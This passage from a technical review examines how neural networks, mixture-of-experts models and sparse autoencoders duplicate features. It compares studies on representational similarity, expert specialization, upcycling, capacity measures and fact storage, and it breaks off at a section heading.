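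Scores also rise when a measure allows more ways to line up two networks. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes three common choices: pairing individual neurons, rotating one network's activations to fit the other's, and fitting an unrestricted linear map between them. Pairing misses shared features that one network has rotated, whereas an unrestricted linear map can overstate the agreement. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tested rotation and unrestricted linear maps on synthetic pairs of representations with a known correlation. When the true correlation was 0.5, rotation gave 0.496 and the linear map gave 0.588; when it was 0.1, they gave 0.093 and 0.151.

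### Networks trained on different data

If skewed data cause duplication, as Park proposes, networks should differ more when they are trained on different appearances of a feature. Few experiments address this. Li and colleagues left the comparison of networks trained on different parts of a data set for future work. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately compared networks trained on the same data, to find out how much agreement is possible under favorable conditions. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* criticizes the field for typically comparing a handful of models on a single data set.

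Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) varied the data in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, but first they trained ten networks of each of two designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the seed. They ran each network on 1,000 test images and calculated how far apart its activations were for every pair of images. Two networks' representations agree on this measure if they place the same pairs close together and the same pairs far apart, even if one representation is a rotated version of the other.

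The networks agreed closely in the first layer but less in deeper ones, where the variance shared by two networks' distances fell to 44 percent in one design and 71 percent in the other. When Mehrer and colleagues trained networks on sets with the same categories but no photographs in common, agreement fell by about as much as it had with a new seed. A difference of that size between two networks or experts is therefore weak evidence of skewed data, because chance alone can produce it.

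The two sets contained different photographs, but neither set was skewed. Both had the same categories in the same proportions, and probably a similar mix of lighting and angles. To test Park's explanation, researchers could train several networks on day photographs and several on night photographs, then check whether networks from different groups differ more than networks from the same group. They would also have to match individual features, because the measure Mehrer and colleagues used compares whole layers and can't identify duplicates.

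It can, however, show where two networks differ. Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category in the final layer of the first design and compared the distances between these averages. By this measure, the networks shared 88 percent of the variance, compared with 44 percent for single images. The networks placed dogs and cats at similar distances from each other, but differed much more in which dogs they placed close together. Mehrer and colleagues point out that the training task required neither kind of similarity, because it did not determine how a network arranged the categories or the images within them. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) found something similar in ResNet-50, a larger image network. The networks had similar clustering scores, but they sorted the images into very different clusters.

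Two such networks would probably both have a "dog" feature by the semantic criterion. Their finer features, such as those that distinguish a dog at noon from a dog at midnight, might have no counterpart. But the 44 percent figure also depends on the distance measure. Mehrer and colleagues used correlation distance, which compares the pattern of activations but ignores their average level and overall scale. With Euclidean distance, the same layer of the same networks gave 74 percent.

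Networks trained on different data do seem to learn some of the same features. Kornblith and colleagues, cited by Mehrer and colleagues, used centered kernel alignment and found that trained networks were more similar to each other than untrained ones, even when they had learned from different sets of object photographs. But Mehrer and colleagues found that agreement between their own networks fell as the networks became more accurate. The two studies used different similarity scores, so it's hard to say whether training on different data makes networks more alike overall.

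### Several subnetworks inside one network

Networks begin to draw on the same capacity when an engineer combines them in an ensemble, which averages their predictions. Li and colleagues suggested that an ensemble could store the features its members have in common only once. By their figures, each network has 1,376 neurons in its five convolutional layers, and about 478 of these have a match in the other network. Removing one neuron from each matched pair would shrink those layers by roughly 17 percent in an ensemble of two. The true figure could be lower, since many matches are too weak for one neuron to replace the other, or higher, if groups of neurons can replace each other where single neurons can't.

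The competition is more direct when several networks share the same neurons. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) studied multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks, which process two or more images at once. Each image has its own first layer and final classifier, but the layers in between are shared. During training, the images are unrelated, and each classifier learns to label its own. After training, the network receives the same image at every input, and averaging its predictions gives an ensemble for little more computation than one network needs. The paper found that the subnetworks, one for each image, behaved like independently trained networks. In a network with several classifiers but only one input image, the classifiers relied on the same features and gave much more similar answers.

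In *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures*, Sun, Ramé and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two subnetworks on CIFAR-100 and measured how much the subnetworks shared features. For each feature that reached the classifiers, they totaled the weights each classifier placed on it and divided the smaller total by the larger. Totals of 1 and 7, for example, give a sharing rate of 1/7, or 14 percent. The overall rate was 4.9 percent in a small network and 8.2 percent in a wider one, so almost every feature served only one subnetwork. The separation began in the first layers, where both subnetworks would presumably need generic features such as edges.

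Sun and colleagues inferred from this that each subnetwork had learned its own copies of the generic features, but they did not match individual features to confirm it. The inference is plausible because Li and colleagues found counterparts for 83 percent of the first-layer neurons in separate networks.

Separation also wastes connections. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. If two subnetworks each use half of the inputs and half of the outputs, each has 50 × 50 = 2,500 weights, and the other 5,000 go unused because they would connect one subnetwork to the other. With four subnetworks, each has 625. In general, each of M equal subnetworks gets 1/M² of the weights.

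The subnetworks stay separate because the two images are unrelated, so a feature used by both classifiers would have to describe two different images at once. The networks that learned addition twice faced a similar routing problem. Sun and colleagues added the missing routing. They pasted a patch of one image into the other, so each position in the later layers belonged mainly to one image. They then hid the other image's positions from each classifier, so both classifiers could use the same feature at different positions.

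The sharing rate rose to 99 percent, but in the small network average accuracy fell from 74.8 to 69.7 percent and varied widely between runs. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the separate first layers, which started from different random weights. The same neuron might encode horizontal edges in the first image and vertical edges in the second, so later layers could not use it consistently. Starting both first layers from the same weights solved the problem. Sun and colleagues also tried allowing sharing early in training and then gradually withdrawing it.

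| Network | Version | Sharing rate | Accuracy of one subnetwork | Accuracy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Separate features | 4.9% | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| Small | Shared features | 99.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Small | Sharing withdrawn gradually | 64.4% | 76.7% | 79.0% |
| Wider | Separate features | 8.2% | 79.4% | 81.9% |
| Wider | Shared features | 99.3% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Wider | Sharing withdrawn gradually | 62.7% | 81.6% | 82.4% |

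With full sharing, the two subnetworks became identical, so averaging their answers no longer helped. The experiment therefore compares one full-sized network with two smaller ones. The full-sized network did better by 4.2 points when neurons were scarce, but by only 0.2 points when the network was wider, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Partial sharing did best in the wider network, though its lead of 0.3 points is no larger than that variation.

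Sharing removed copies, but it also let the network use the connections between the two halves, which would help even if the halves had no features in common. The gain of 4.2 points therefore doesn't measure the harm from duplicated features alone. *Ex uno plures* (2021) found that even three subnetworks could significantly reduce the accuracy of a MIMO version of ResNet-18, a common image network, while a different way of dividing the same network made room for many more. The paper suggests that MIMO networks may struggle partly because training becomes harder as the number of simultaneous images grows, which would lower accuracy even without duplicated features.

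## Duplication between the experts of one model

The experts of one model share a memory budget, so when two of them learn the same feature, the second copy takes up room that another feature could have used. Sparse autoencoders divided into experts give the clearest measurements of how often this happens, because each feature has its own dictionary entry and researchers can count the copies. In language models, the evidence is less direct and comes from what an expert's output contains, which inputs the router sends it, and what the model loses when that expert is removed.

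### Copies in a divided dictionary

Mudide and colleagues call their autoencoder with experts the Switch SAE. It saves computation by scoring only the entries of the one expert that the router picks. The researchers trained it and ordinary autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens of web text. To compare them at equal size, they gave an ordinary autoencoder one dictionary of 24,576 entries and split the same number of entries among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts in the Switch SAE. With 128 experts, each holds 192 entries, and the Switch SAE needs roughly 1/128 of the ordinary autoencoder's computation.

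In the divided dictionaries, 5 to 10 percent of entries had a neighbor with a decoder cosine above 0.9, compared with none in the undivided one. The share rose with the number of experts and fell as L0, the number of entries that can be active per input, increased. The average similarity between an entry and its nearest neighbor followed much the same pattern, so adding experts also increased looser overlap.

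Mudide and colleagues argue that some copying is unavoidable because the chosen expert has to reconstruct the whole activation vector alone. Suppose expert 1 has the entry for "dog", expert 2 has the entry for "car", and both dogs and cars appear in texts about the night. If only expert 1 has an entry for "night", expert 2 can't fully reconstruct the activation vector for a text about a car at night. The same problem arises for any feature that occurs with many topics, such as "past tense", so no division of the features avoids it entirely. An expert could leave out such a feature instead of copying it, but its reconstruction error would be larger.

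This kind of duplication requires neither of the conditions in Park's explanation. Even if GPT-2 encoded "night" along the same direction in every text, the experts would still need several copies of it. The 5 to 10 percent figure counts near-exact copies that arise from the routing, so it is weak evidence of how often experts learn a feature differently, which is Park's concern.

Some experts overlapped much more than others. In an autoencoder with 16 experts and an L0 of 64, every pair of experts had an average nearest-neighbor similarity above the baseline of 0.2. Expert 0 had little in common with most of the others, while experts 7 and 10 were highly similar.

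They also drew a two-dimensional map of the encoder vectors in an autoencoder with eight experts. Vectors from the same expert mostly lay close together, but around the edge were isolated points that turned out to be tight groups of vectors from different experts. An entry's encoder vector determines which inputs activate it, so the entries in such a group would respond to much the same inputs if their experts received them. This supports the count based on decoder vectors.

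Frequent features may be the most likely to have copies. Mudide and colleagues gave a language model a description of each entry and asked it to predict which passages would activate that entry. The model correctly identified more of the activating passages for divided dictionaries than for undivided ones of the same total size, but it also had more false positives. They interpret this as evidence of duplicated frequent features, which are easier to detect when present but also easier to predict wrongly when absent. This evidence is indirect because they didn't compare the frequencies of duplicated and unique entries.

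Mudide and colleagues also suspected that duplicates explain why the Switch SAE reconstructs activations slightly less well than an undivided dictionary of the same size. With eight experts, it explained 98.7 percent of the variance in the main activations at layer 8, compared with 98.9 percent for the undivided dictionary. For the output of the layer's feedforward block, the figures were 73.3 and 78.2 percent. But duplicates can't be the whole explanation, because they were most common at small values of L0, where they report that the Switch SAE did particularly well. Some of the error may come from vectors sent to an expert that lacks the right entries.

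### Letting several experts contribute

If two experts can process the same vector, one could hold "dog" and the other "night", and neither would need a copy of the other's entry. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Redundancy* on the same layer of GPT-2, again with 24,576 entries in total. Their Scale SAE has 64 experts with two active, 128 with four active or 256 with eight active. In each case it scores 768 entries per input and keeps the k highest-scoring entries across all the active experts.

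Experts that were active together overlapped less. With only one active expert, a large share of entries had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and this share was much lower with two or more. Entries resembled others in the same expert but not those in different experts. Two active experts were enough to get most of the improvement in reconstruction.

Xu and colleagues also ran 1,500 past-tense verbs through the autoencoders. With one active expert, the verbs were spread fairly evenly over the experts, so many experts would have needed their own past-tense feature. With several active, a few experts handled most of the verbs. We would expect this if the experts had divided up the features instead of copying them.

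Duplication can make a dictionary look more diverse than it is. Xu and colleagues counted how many dictionary entries both tokens in a pair activated. The count was low for the autoencoder with one active expert, which they attribute to duplicate entries, although a low count would normally suggest that the entries were specific. If "walked" goes to expert 3 and "jumped" goes to expert 9, each expert can use its own entry for "past tense", and the two words then have no active entry in common.

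The Scale SAE's second component, feature scaling, pushes the encoder vectors within an expert apart. It splits each vector into the expert's average and a deviation from that average, then multiplies the deviation by 1 + ω, where ω is learned during training. Suppose an expert has the encoder vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), whose cosine is 0.98. Their average is (1, 0) and their deviations are (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). With ω = 4, the vectors become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the cosine drops to 0.6. An ordinary expert could also represent these vectors, so scaling makes them easier to learn but doesn't give the expert new abilities. In the experiments, ω always converged to a positive value.

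In the abstract, Xu and colleagues claim that their whole method reduces redundancy by 99 percent compared with existing autoencoders that have experts. In the experiments, they report a reduction of over 50 percent from feature scaling alone, at an L0 of 16. These figures could both be true. For example, if activating several experts lowered the share of duplicates from 10 to 0.2 percent, and scaling then halved it to 0.1 percent, the total reduction would be 99 percent. But they don't break down the 99 percent figure or name the settings behind it, so the 50 percent figure is easier to interpret.

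They also disagree with Mudide and colleagues about whether the Switch SAE beats an undivided autoencoder that uses the same amount of computation. The comparisons involved dictionaries of very different sizes.

| Comparison | Undivided dictionary | Switch SAE | Result for the Switch SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mudide and colleagues, equal computation | 24,576 entries | 2, 4 or 8 experts with 24,576 entries each | Better |
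| Mudide and colleagues, equal size | 24,576 entries | 16 to 128 experts, including 32 with 768 entries each | Slightly worse |
| Xu and colleagues, equal computation | 768 entries | 32 experts with 768 entries each | No better |

The difference in size explains only part of the disagreement. Both groups trained a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 entries each, on the same layer and for the same number of steps. Mudide and colleagues found that it performed nearly as well as an undivided dictionary of 24,576 entries, so it should have easily beaten one with only 768. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it did not. Their version probably trained less well, since they describe autoencoders with a single active expert as unstable.

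Xu and colleagues attribute the Switch SAE's poor result to redundancy. But if 10 percent of its entries were duplicates, it would still have more than 22,000 different entries, compared with 768 in the undivided dictionary. That many near-exact copies can't cancel the advantage of having so many more distinct entries. If the baseline trained badly, the comparison also overstates the Scale SAE's improvement.

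Some duplicates remained in the Scale SAE. When Xu and colleagues examined the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, two of the eight strongest entries stood for the company Apple and its software, and both belonged to expert 50. The division of labor between experts was also imperfect, since expert 0 had entries for plants, fruits, plural nouns and countable nouns. Xu and colleagues named each entry after the five tokens that activated it most, so the two Apple entries are duplicates by meaning but may still differ in function.

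### Reading one property from every expert

The experts of a language model have no list of features to compare, so researchers often choose one property and look for it in each expert. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this for moral content in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model with 16 layers of 64 experts each. In each layer, eight experts process each token.

The test used 240 pairs of sentences, each with one moral and one neutral sentence. In one pair, a manager promotes the most qualified candidate despite personal ties in the moral sentence, and whoever applied first in the neutral one. For each sentence, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the vectors that reach the experts in a layer over all tokens, passed the average through all 64 experts regardless of the router, and trained a separate linear probe on each expert's output to tell moral from neutral sentences. Guessing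 would give 50 percent accuracy.

Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 exceeded 75 percent accuracy on 96 held-out sentences, and the other four reached at least 72 percent. In layer 14, the average was 93 percent and the weakest expert reached 84.4 percent. These results might suggest that the model has learned to recognize moral content 64 times in every layer.

Reblitz-Richardson did not report a comparison with randomly initialized experts, so we can't tell whether the trained experts detect moral content or only pass it along. All 64 experts received the same vector, which probably already contained moral content from earlier layers. A probe on a layer's full activations, which include the results of earlier layers, peaked at 99 percent.

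Reblitz-Richardson also tested earlier versions of the model. After 0.4 percent of training, 1,006 of the 1,024 probes already exceeded 75 percent. This is consistent with barely trained experts passing information along. But the model had by then processed 20 billion tokens, enough to learn a good deal, so the early version can't substitute for a random expert.

The lack of a control also weakens the study's main conclusion, that no expert specializes in moral content. If random experts preserve the information, a real specialist wouldn't stand out. The router's probability of choosing any given expert differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between moral and neutral sentences, which is separate evidence for the conclusion. The model doesn't seem to reserve particular experts for moral sentences, but the router's probabilities don't show whether other experts hold copies of the same information.

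Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations of OLMoE and a comparable dense model, meaning one without experts. On average, OLMoE's moral content became unreadable at about a quarter of the noise level that the dense model could tolerate. We might expect the opposite if OLMoE did have 64 copies of a feature. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low tolerance to "output dilution". The combined output of OLMoE's experts varied 74 times less between texts than the output of the dense model's feedforward blocks, so the same noise was relatively larger.

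Averaging the eight active experts can account for only a small part of the factor of 74. If all eight outputs were identical, their average would vary as much as each one. If they were unrelated but equally strong, it would vary 1/√8 times as much, or about a third. The individual outputs must therefore be much smaller or largely cancel out. The fragility concerns the size of the signal, so we can't use it to infer how many experts compute that signal.

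### Specialized experts

Other studies have found clear differences between experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used probes to compare neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts language models with neurons in dense models. It found that expert neurons respond to fewer unrelated concepts, especially when the router activates a small fraction of the experts. It describes experts as specialists in narrow linguistic and semantic tasks rather than in broad subjects or individual words. Neurons with a clear meaning could still have counterparts in other experts, and they would be easier to match.

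A common argument for specialization is that texts on different subjects activate different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute this to the router, which computes each expert's score as a weighted sum of the token's activations. Tokens with similar activations therefore get similar scores and go to similar experts. The paper confirmed this in five models, but also found that tokens with very different activations sometimes went to the same experts.

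Experts can receive different inputs and still learn the same features. Specialized routing may even cause this duplication, as with the day and night experts that both need to detect dogs. Evidence that experts receive different inputs therefore doesn't count against duplication unless it also shows that they compute different things.

The load-balancing loss can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues wrote each token's activations as μ + ξ, where μ is the part that all tokens share and ξ is the part that differs. They proved that, under a simplified version of the loss, the router has to give μ almost the same score for every expert. Suppose μ adds 3 to expert 1's score and nothing to expert 2's, while ξ adds 1 to one expert's score and subtracts 1 from the other's. The scores are either 4 and −1 or 2 and 1, so the router sends every token to expert 1. If μ adds the same amount to both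 scores, the choice of expert depends only on ξ, and the tokens can be divided evenly.

The router therefore tends to ignore whatever its inputs have in common. If a batch of training text is mostly about dogs, "dog" is part of μ, and the router will divide the dog texts among the experts by some other property. Training then pushes each expert to learn about dogs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why experts trained with load balancing over small batches can lose their specialization. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with this kind of load-balancing loss, they found that the router suppressed the shared direction in deeper layers. They did not see this in models that balance their experts in other ways.

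Experts may specialize in categories that people don't recognize. Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 models had written for 30 competition math problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, roughly the same overlap as between one writer's solutions to different problems. Experts that look redundant when we sort texts by subject may therefore specialize in something other than subject.

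Whether an expert seems redundant can also depend on the inputs. In each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 most-used of 32 experts. When they tested the model on prompts alone, its prediction error rose by less than 10 percent, which suggested that the other 20 were nearly superfluous. But the error rose substantially when the text also included answers to the prompts, so the model did need some of the removed experts.

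Removing experts is more informative if they have well-defined roles. In *Monet*, Jungwoo Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built a language model with 262,144 tiny experts in each layer. To save memory, they divided each expert into two parts and stored 512 versions of each part, which gives 512 × 512 combinations. Each expert therefore shares its first part with 511 others and its second part with another 511. They also added a term to the training error that rewards the router for choosing experts with confidence, so the experts specialize partly because the training deliberately encouraged it.

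In a version of Monet trained on code, Park and colleagues assigned experts to the programming language for which the router favored them most clearly. They then removed each language's experts and measured the share of programming problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Experts removed | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other languages (points) |
|---|---|---|
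| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

The remaining experts couldn't fully replace the missing ones, so the Python experts contained something that wasn't fully duplicated elsewhere. But other features may still be duplicated. Python and Java both have loops, for example, and removing the Python experts barely affected Java. The model may have a single loop feature in an expert used for all languages, or separate copies for Python and Java. Either arrangement would produce these results. To tell them apart, researchers could send Java code through the Python experts and check whether they can replace the experts it normally uses.

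Some experts in Monet are examples of sharing. One expert in the code model responded to text strings across several programming languages. In a model trained on ordinary text, one expert responded to "Bay" in place names such as "Bay Area", while another responded to the same letters in "Bayesian". These experts responded to meaning rather than spelling, but Park and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how common such experts are.

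Broader subjects were harder to isolate with the same method. Park and colleagues counted an expert as specialized in a subject if the router was at least twice as likely to choose it for that subject as for any other. Removing the chemistry experts lowered accuracy in chemistry by 5.5 points, but removing the law experts lowered accuracy in law by only 0.8. OLMoE had no specialized experts by this standard. It has only 64 experts per layer, so each probably has to cover many topics, and uniform routing could result from these mixed roles as well as from duplication.

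### Experts that begin as copies

Some mixtures of experts start with identical experts. In a method called upcycling, engineers take a trained dense model, copy its feedforward block into every expert, add a router with random weights, and continue training. This takes less compute than training the mixture from scratch. With eight experts, seven are redundant at the start, because any one could replace the others.

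If every expert initially computes the same function E(x) and the weights of the selected experts sum to one, the output is E(x) whichever experts the router chooses. Changing the choice can't reduce the prediction error, so at first only the load-balancing loss trains the router. The experts begin to differ because each one trains on different tokens, but random routing may give them such similar mixtures of tokens that they diverge slowly.

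The copies sometimes remain mostly unused. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) compared ways of training a model with eight experts per layer. With plain upcycling and the load balanced over all the data together, the model always selected the same two experts in each layer, while most of the others did little or nothing. The paper's alternative replaces part of each expert's copied weights with new random ones. Replacing half of them made the model tend to use different experts for Japanese text, English text and code, as a model trained from scratch did.

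Engineers can also make the experts differ before joining them. *Nexus* (2024) combined dense models trained on separate collections of text, and the experts largely stayed specialized. The router sent 63.0 percent of tokens from scientific papers to the matching expert, 64.7 percent of those from books and 69.8 percent of those from Wikipedia. For C4, a broad collection of web pages, only 40.9 percent went to the matching expert, and each of the others received about 20 percent. All the experts therefore continued to train on general web text, which favors keeping the same general features in each.

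Starting with more varied experts may make little difference in the long run. *Skywork-MoE* (2024) built one mixture from eight identical copies of a model and another from models trained on different data: three copies of a Chinese model, three of an English one, one code model and the original. The varied mixture had a slight advantage at first, but after 90 billion tokens of training, the difference in prediction error was below 0.01, which corresponds to about 1 percent in the probability assigned to each token. This comparison doesn't show whether the identical copies diverged or both mixtures ended up with many duplicates that hardly affected the error.

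*An upcycling method for creating true experts within a Mixture-of-Experts structure* (Ahn, 2026) describes cluster-aware upcycling, a method from LG AI Research that tries to give each copy a different role from the start. The method runs sample data through the dense model and sorts the activations by direction into clusters, one for each expert. It then gives each expert a reduced version of the dense block that preserves what matters most for its cluster. The router's starting weights for an expert are the center of that expert's cluster, so similar inputs go to the same expert from the beginning.

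As a simplified example, suppose the dense block turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, x₂). One cluster of inputs varies mainly in x₁ and the other mainly in x₂. Plain upcycling would give both experts the full function. If each expert instead keeps only the direction that matters most for its cluster, one computes (2x₁, 0) and the other (0, x₂). The cosine similarity between their weights falls from 1 to 0. The real method keeps more than one direction per expert, so some overlap remains.

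The researchers also added a training term for tokens whose best expert is unclear. For these tokens, the model learns from a slowly updated average of its earlier versions in which all experts are active. They tested the whole method on two versions of CLIP that divide images into patches of different sizes, both starting from a dense model trained for 15 epochs (passes through its data). According to Ahn, the experts' weights became less similar than under plain upcycling, routing became more decisive, and the models generally recognized and retrieved images better. Most of the benefit came from the new starting weights, since the extra training term had a limited effect by itself.

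Weight similarity is more meaningful here than for separately trained networks, because the experts all start from the same neurons in the same order. But it compares whole experts, so the average similarity between them could fall even if they all kept the same feature. For example, if the clusters separate day photographs from night photographs, both clusters still contain dogs, and each expert would keep the parts of the dense block that help to recognize them.

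## What duplicates cost, and when they help

If a day expert and a night expert each have a dog detector, the duplicate takes up space that can be measured in slots, dimensions or bits. This makes the model worse only if that space could have held something more useful.

### Lost slots

If g units do work that one of them could do alone, the system loses g − 1 slots. A divided dictionary like those of Mudide and colleagues, with 24,576 entries and 10 percent of them near-exact copies, loses 1,229 slots if the copies form pairs and 2,304 if they form groups of 16.

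The same calculation applies to a language model layer with experts. Suppose the layer has 64 experts with 1,000 slots each, and every expert stores the same 100 features. If all the experts could use a single copy of each feature, the other 63 copies would be unnecessary. These duplicates take up 63 × 100 = 6,300 of the layer's 64,000 slots, or 9.8 percent. Adding experts would barely raise this percentage, which can't exceed 10 percent because the common features fill only 100 of each expert's 1,000 slots. A shared expert could store these features once, but every token would have to pass through it.

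### Many entries for one continuous feature

A dictionary can also use many entries for a single feature without containing exact copies. This may happen when a feature varies continuously, like the direction an object faces, which a network might encode as points on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from such a circle. Each entry was active on one stretch of the circle, and together they covered it. Adding entries slightly lowered the training loss because the entries could activate more sparsely.

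With 24 entries evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag all of them as duplicates. No entry can replace its neighbor exactly, because each covers a different part of the circle. But four entries, one for each direction along two axes, could reconstruct the whole circle. The other 20 only make the activations sparser.

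To work out how harmful duplicates could be, Michaud and colleagues treated training as a choice of how many dictionary entries nᵢ to give each feature i. The total loss is Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is the feature's frequency and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it has nᵢ entries. If every feature is either on or off, one entry per feature is enough, and a larger dictionary finds rarer features, but a continuous feature can keep taking up more entries.

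The number of features a dictionary finds depends on two rates. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of dictionary entries spent on it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many entries finds only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary of 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

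Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. They measured a β of about 0.05 for points on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions. But when the feature's strength varied too, which they consider more realistic, adding entries stopped helping at about two per dimension. Their estimates of α are also uncertain. They infer values of 0.5 to 0.7 from how activation frequencies fall in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, where the measured exponents were −0.57 and −0.74. Under their formula, these exponents equal −(1+α), which would make α negative.

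The Gemma dictionaries contained few entries with extremely similar neighbors. In one with about 262,000 entries, the researchers found a small group whose nearest neighbor had a cosine above 0.97, and those neighbors never activated across more than 250 million tokens. They waste slots, but there are at most about a hundred of them. In a dictionary of 7,680 entries for InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction had very similar neighbors. Michaud and colleagues note that these could be plain duplicates, which this type of autoencoder doesn't strongly discourage because its penalty is the same whether one entry contributes 5 or two copies contribute 2 and 3.

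### Shared and separate dimensions

A copy that fills a slot doesn't always use another dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity that a layer gives to feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the vector that encodes the feature and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The result is the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and falls as other features overlap with it. The total over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions.

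If two copies of "dog" both lie along (1, 0), each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so together they use one dimension. If they are in separate experts, they don't overlap, so each uses a full dimension.

Two versions that differ in direction fall between these cases. In the toy model of day and night detectors, a moderate difference between the forms and a 95 percent skew gave the detectors a cosine of 0.66. In one activation space, each would have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.66²), or about 0.7, and together they would take up 1.39 dimensions. A feature that a system learns in two different ways can therefore take up more capacity than an exact copy, as Park's argument implies. But the extra 0.39 dimensions aren't necessarily wasted, because the difference between the two detectors' activations shows whether it is day or night.

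Chaudhari and colleagues applied nearly the same formula to toy mixtures of experts and added up the capacity of every feature in every expert. The total came close to the number of experts times the number of dimensions in each, so the mixtures filled their dimensions as efficiently as dense models. The experts could still duplicate features, because the sum counts a feature once for each expert that encodes it. For example, if two experts have two dimensions each and both encode "dog" and "night", the total is 4, although the model encodes only two distinct features.

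The mixtures also represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, a dense model with six dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, while three experts with two dimensions each together represented 8. In larger models with 100 features and 20 total dimensions, the dense model always had the lowest reconstruction error, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the difference to the dense model's greater use of superposition. They didn't measure how much of it came from features that several experts shared.

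### Stored facts

For language models, we can also measure capacity in bits of factual knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, each containing about 47.6 bits of information besides the name. They used the probabilities a model assigned to the correct facts to calculate how many bits it had learned. Models of very different sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times.

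Duplicated facts should lower this figure, since a second copy uses parameters without adding knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a mixture with 32 experts per layer that used about one parameter in 11 for each token. If every expert had stored the same facts, capacity per parameter would have fallen by a factor of about 11. It fell by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100, so duplication reduced capacity by at most 23 percent and 33 percent, respectively.

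This is good evidence that experts can divide facts between them, but it may not apply to features that occur everywhere. A birthday belongs to one person, so a single expert can store it. Many experts may need to recognize negation or the past tense, and the measurement doesn't count those features.

The same study tested whether a dense model stores a fact separately for each way of expressing it. A language model wrote 40 versions of every biography. Capacity stayed nearly the same, whereas storing a separate copy of the facts for each wording would have reduced it by a factor of up to 40. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the slight decrease to irrelevant details in the new texts. Varying the wording therefore caused little duplication here. However, one model saw all the versions, so the experiment lacked the skew that Park considers necessary.

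Repetition in the training data was harmless too. When seven eighths of the training text was biographies of the same 1,000 people, the model learned as much about everyone else as it did without that text. When the added text instead described 100 million people with little repetition, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20, even though those facts appeared just as often. Repeating a fact in training evidently doesn't make it take up much more of the model's capacity.

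### Facts needed in two places

A model may need two copies of a fact because of the order in which its layers run. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, studied questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The model has to find Bob's mother, then look up her boss. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If an early layer stores people's bosses, the model can't go back to it after finding the mother, so a later layer needs the same fact.

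Suppose each of 1,000 people has 17 relations, such as "mother" and "boss". Every answer is one of the 1,000 people, so it contains about 10 bits.

| What the model stores | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact once | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Every fact twice | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-step answer separately | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. They calculated how much each model must have stored under these three assumptions. The assumption that models store every fact twice gave the best match to a limit of 2 bits per parameter.

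The models' answers to new questions also suggested that they stored separate copies of facts. Every fact appeared in training as a one-step question. But if the researchers removed a fact from the second position in all two-step training questions, the models couldn't use it there. They could answer new combinations if both facts had appeared in the positions where they were needed. Models that wrote out the intermediate answer seemed to store each fact only once, since the written answer goes back through the early layers.

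Johnston and colleagues don't consider the capacity evidence conclusive. In one-step tests with comparable settings, their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter. If that is the true limit, the assumption of two copies, which gave a match at nearly 2 bits, overstates what the models stored, and the average fact would have had somewhat fewer than two copies. Linear probes gave no support either, since the intermediate answer was no easier to read from models that seemed to perform two lookups than from models that seemed to memorize every answer.

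If the models do store such facts twice, the later copy takes up a lot of capacity but isn't redundant, because the earlier copy can't replace it in a single pass. The later copy would become redundant if the models always wrote out their steps.

### When capacity is scarce

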